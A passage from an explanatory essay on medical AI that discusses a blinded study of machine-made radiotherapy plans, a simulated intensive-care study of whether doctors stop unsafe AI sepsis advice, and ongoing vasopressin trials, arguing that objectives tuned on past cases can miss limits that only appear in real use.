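In a *blinded comparison*, experts choose between two plans without knowing who or what produced them. They can reject a plan for breaking a limit they have never stated, as long as the fault is visible in the plan.

Chris McIntosh and colleagues at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto compared radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer in this way in 2021. For each patient, a machine-learning program made one plan and planning specialists made another, and radiation oncologists judged both. The study covered 100 patients, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T Researchers Examine Use of AI in Radiation Oncology* (2021). The first 50 cases were a simulation using past patients. For the rest, the chosen plan would treat the patient. Ridley, in *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, gives the results:

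| | Past patients | Patients awaiting treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologists chose the program's plan | 83% | 61% |
| Oncologists rated the program's plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |

The researchers attribute the drop from 83% to 61% mainly to a change in how physicians saw and valued the program's plans. Blinding should have prevented simple prejudice against machines, unless the oncologists could recognize the program's style. The oncologists may have noticed different things, or been less willing to accept some risks, when a patient's treatment depended on the choice. If so, an objective tuned to experts' choices about past or invented cases could miss limits that the same experts apply at work.

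Oncologists still preferred the program's plans in most real cases. The process also took a median of 47 hours instead of 118, and the hospital now uses it for most of its prostate cancer treatments.

### Do clinicians stop unsafe advice?

Hospitals could accept an imperfect objective if doctors reliably caught its mistakes. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor for six sepsis patients, before and after seeing a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written all six recommendations and made two of them unsafe. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, according to *Eye tracking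 insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*.

Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. Including cases where they asked for a senior opinion raises the first figure to 92%. They looked more at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, but no more at its explanations. Two junior doctors changed their minds and let unsafe advice through when the nurse argued for following it.

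A real system might give unsafe advice much less often than the simulated one. If 10 recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe, doctors who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop about 8 of them, along with 287 of the 990 safe ones. This would protect some patients, but many others would lose whatever benefit the system offered.

The unsafe advice in the simulation was also extreme, such as sharply raising the vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Doctors would probably miss more errors if the doses were only slightly wrong. The doctors in the simulation had neither the time pressure nor the other patients they would have on a real ward.

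### Trials

A randomized trial assigns patients to a policy or to ordinary care by chance, so sicker patients are not more likely to end up in one group. Good results on past records can't replace such a trial. Festor and colleagues mention an alert system for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened patients' outcomes when it was used.

No trial of the OVISS rule itself appears to have begun. Two trials are studying the simpler question of when to start vasopressin:

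- ClinicalTrialsFind's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* describes a study with 2,050 participants that tests recommendations about the threshold for starting the drug. It has stopped recruiting but is still under way.
- A pilot at the Cleveland Clinic is recruiting 300 patients, according to PlainTrial. Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock* explains that an alert prompts doctors to start vasopressin at 10 to 20 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute in one group and at 20 to 35 in the other.

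For an 80 kg patient, the median doses in OVISS correspond to 16 micrograms per minute for the program and about 30 for the doctors, so the Cleveland groups are close to the two approaches. If early vasopressin works better in Cleveland, that would support the program's general advice but not its hour-by-hour decisions.

A trial can also fail to reveal a limit if nobody measures the harm from breaking it. A farmer could test the two wheat plans on randomly chosen strips of one field. If she weighed only that season's grain, plan B would come out 200 kg ahead, even though its extra passes compact the soil, which might reduce her harvests for years.
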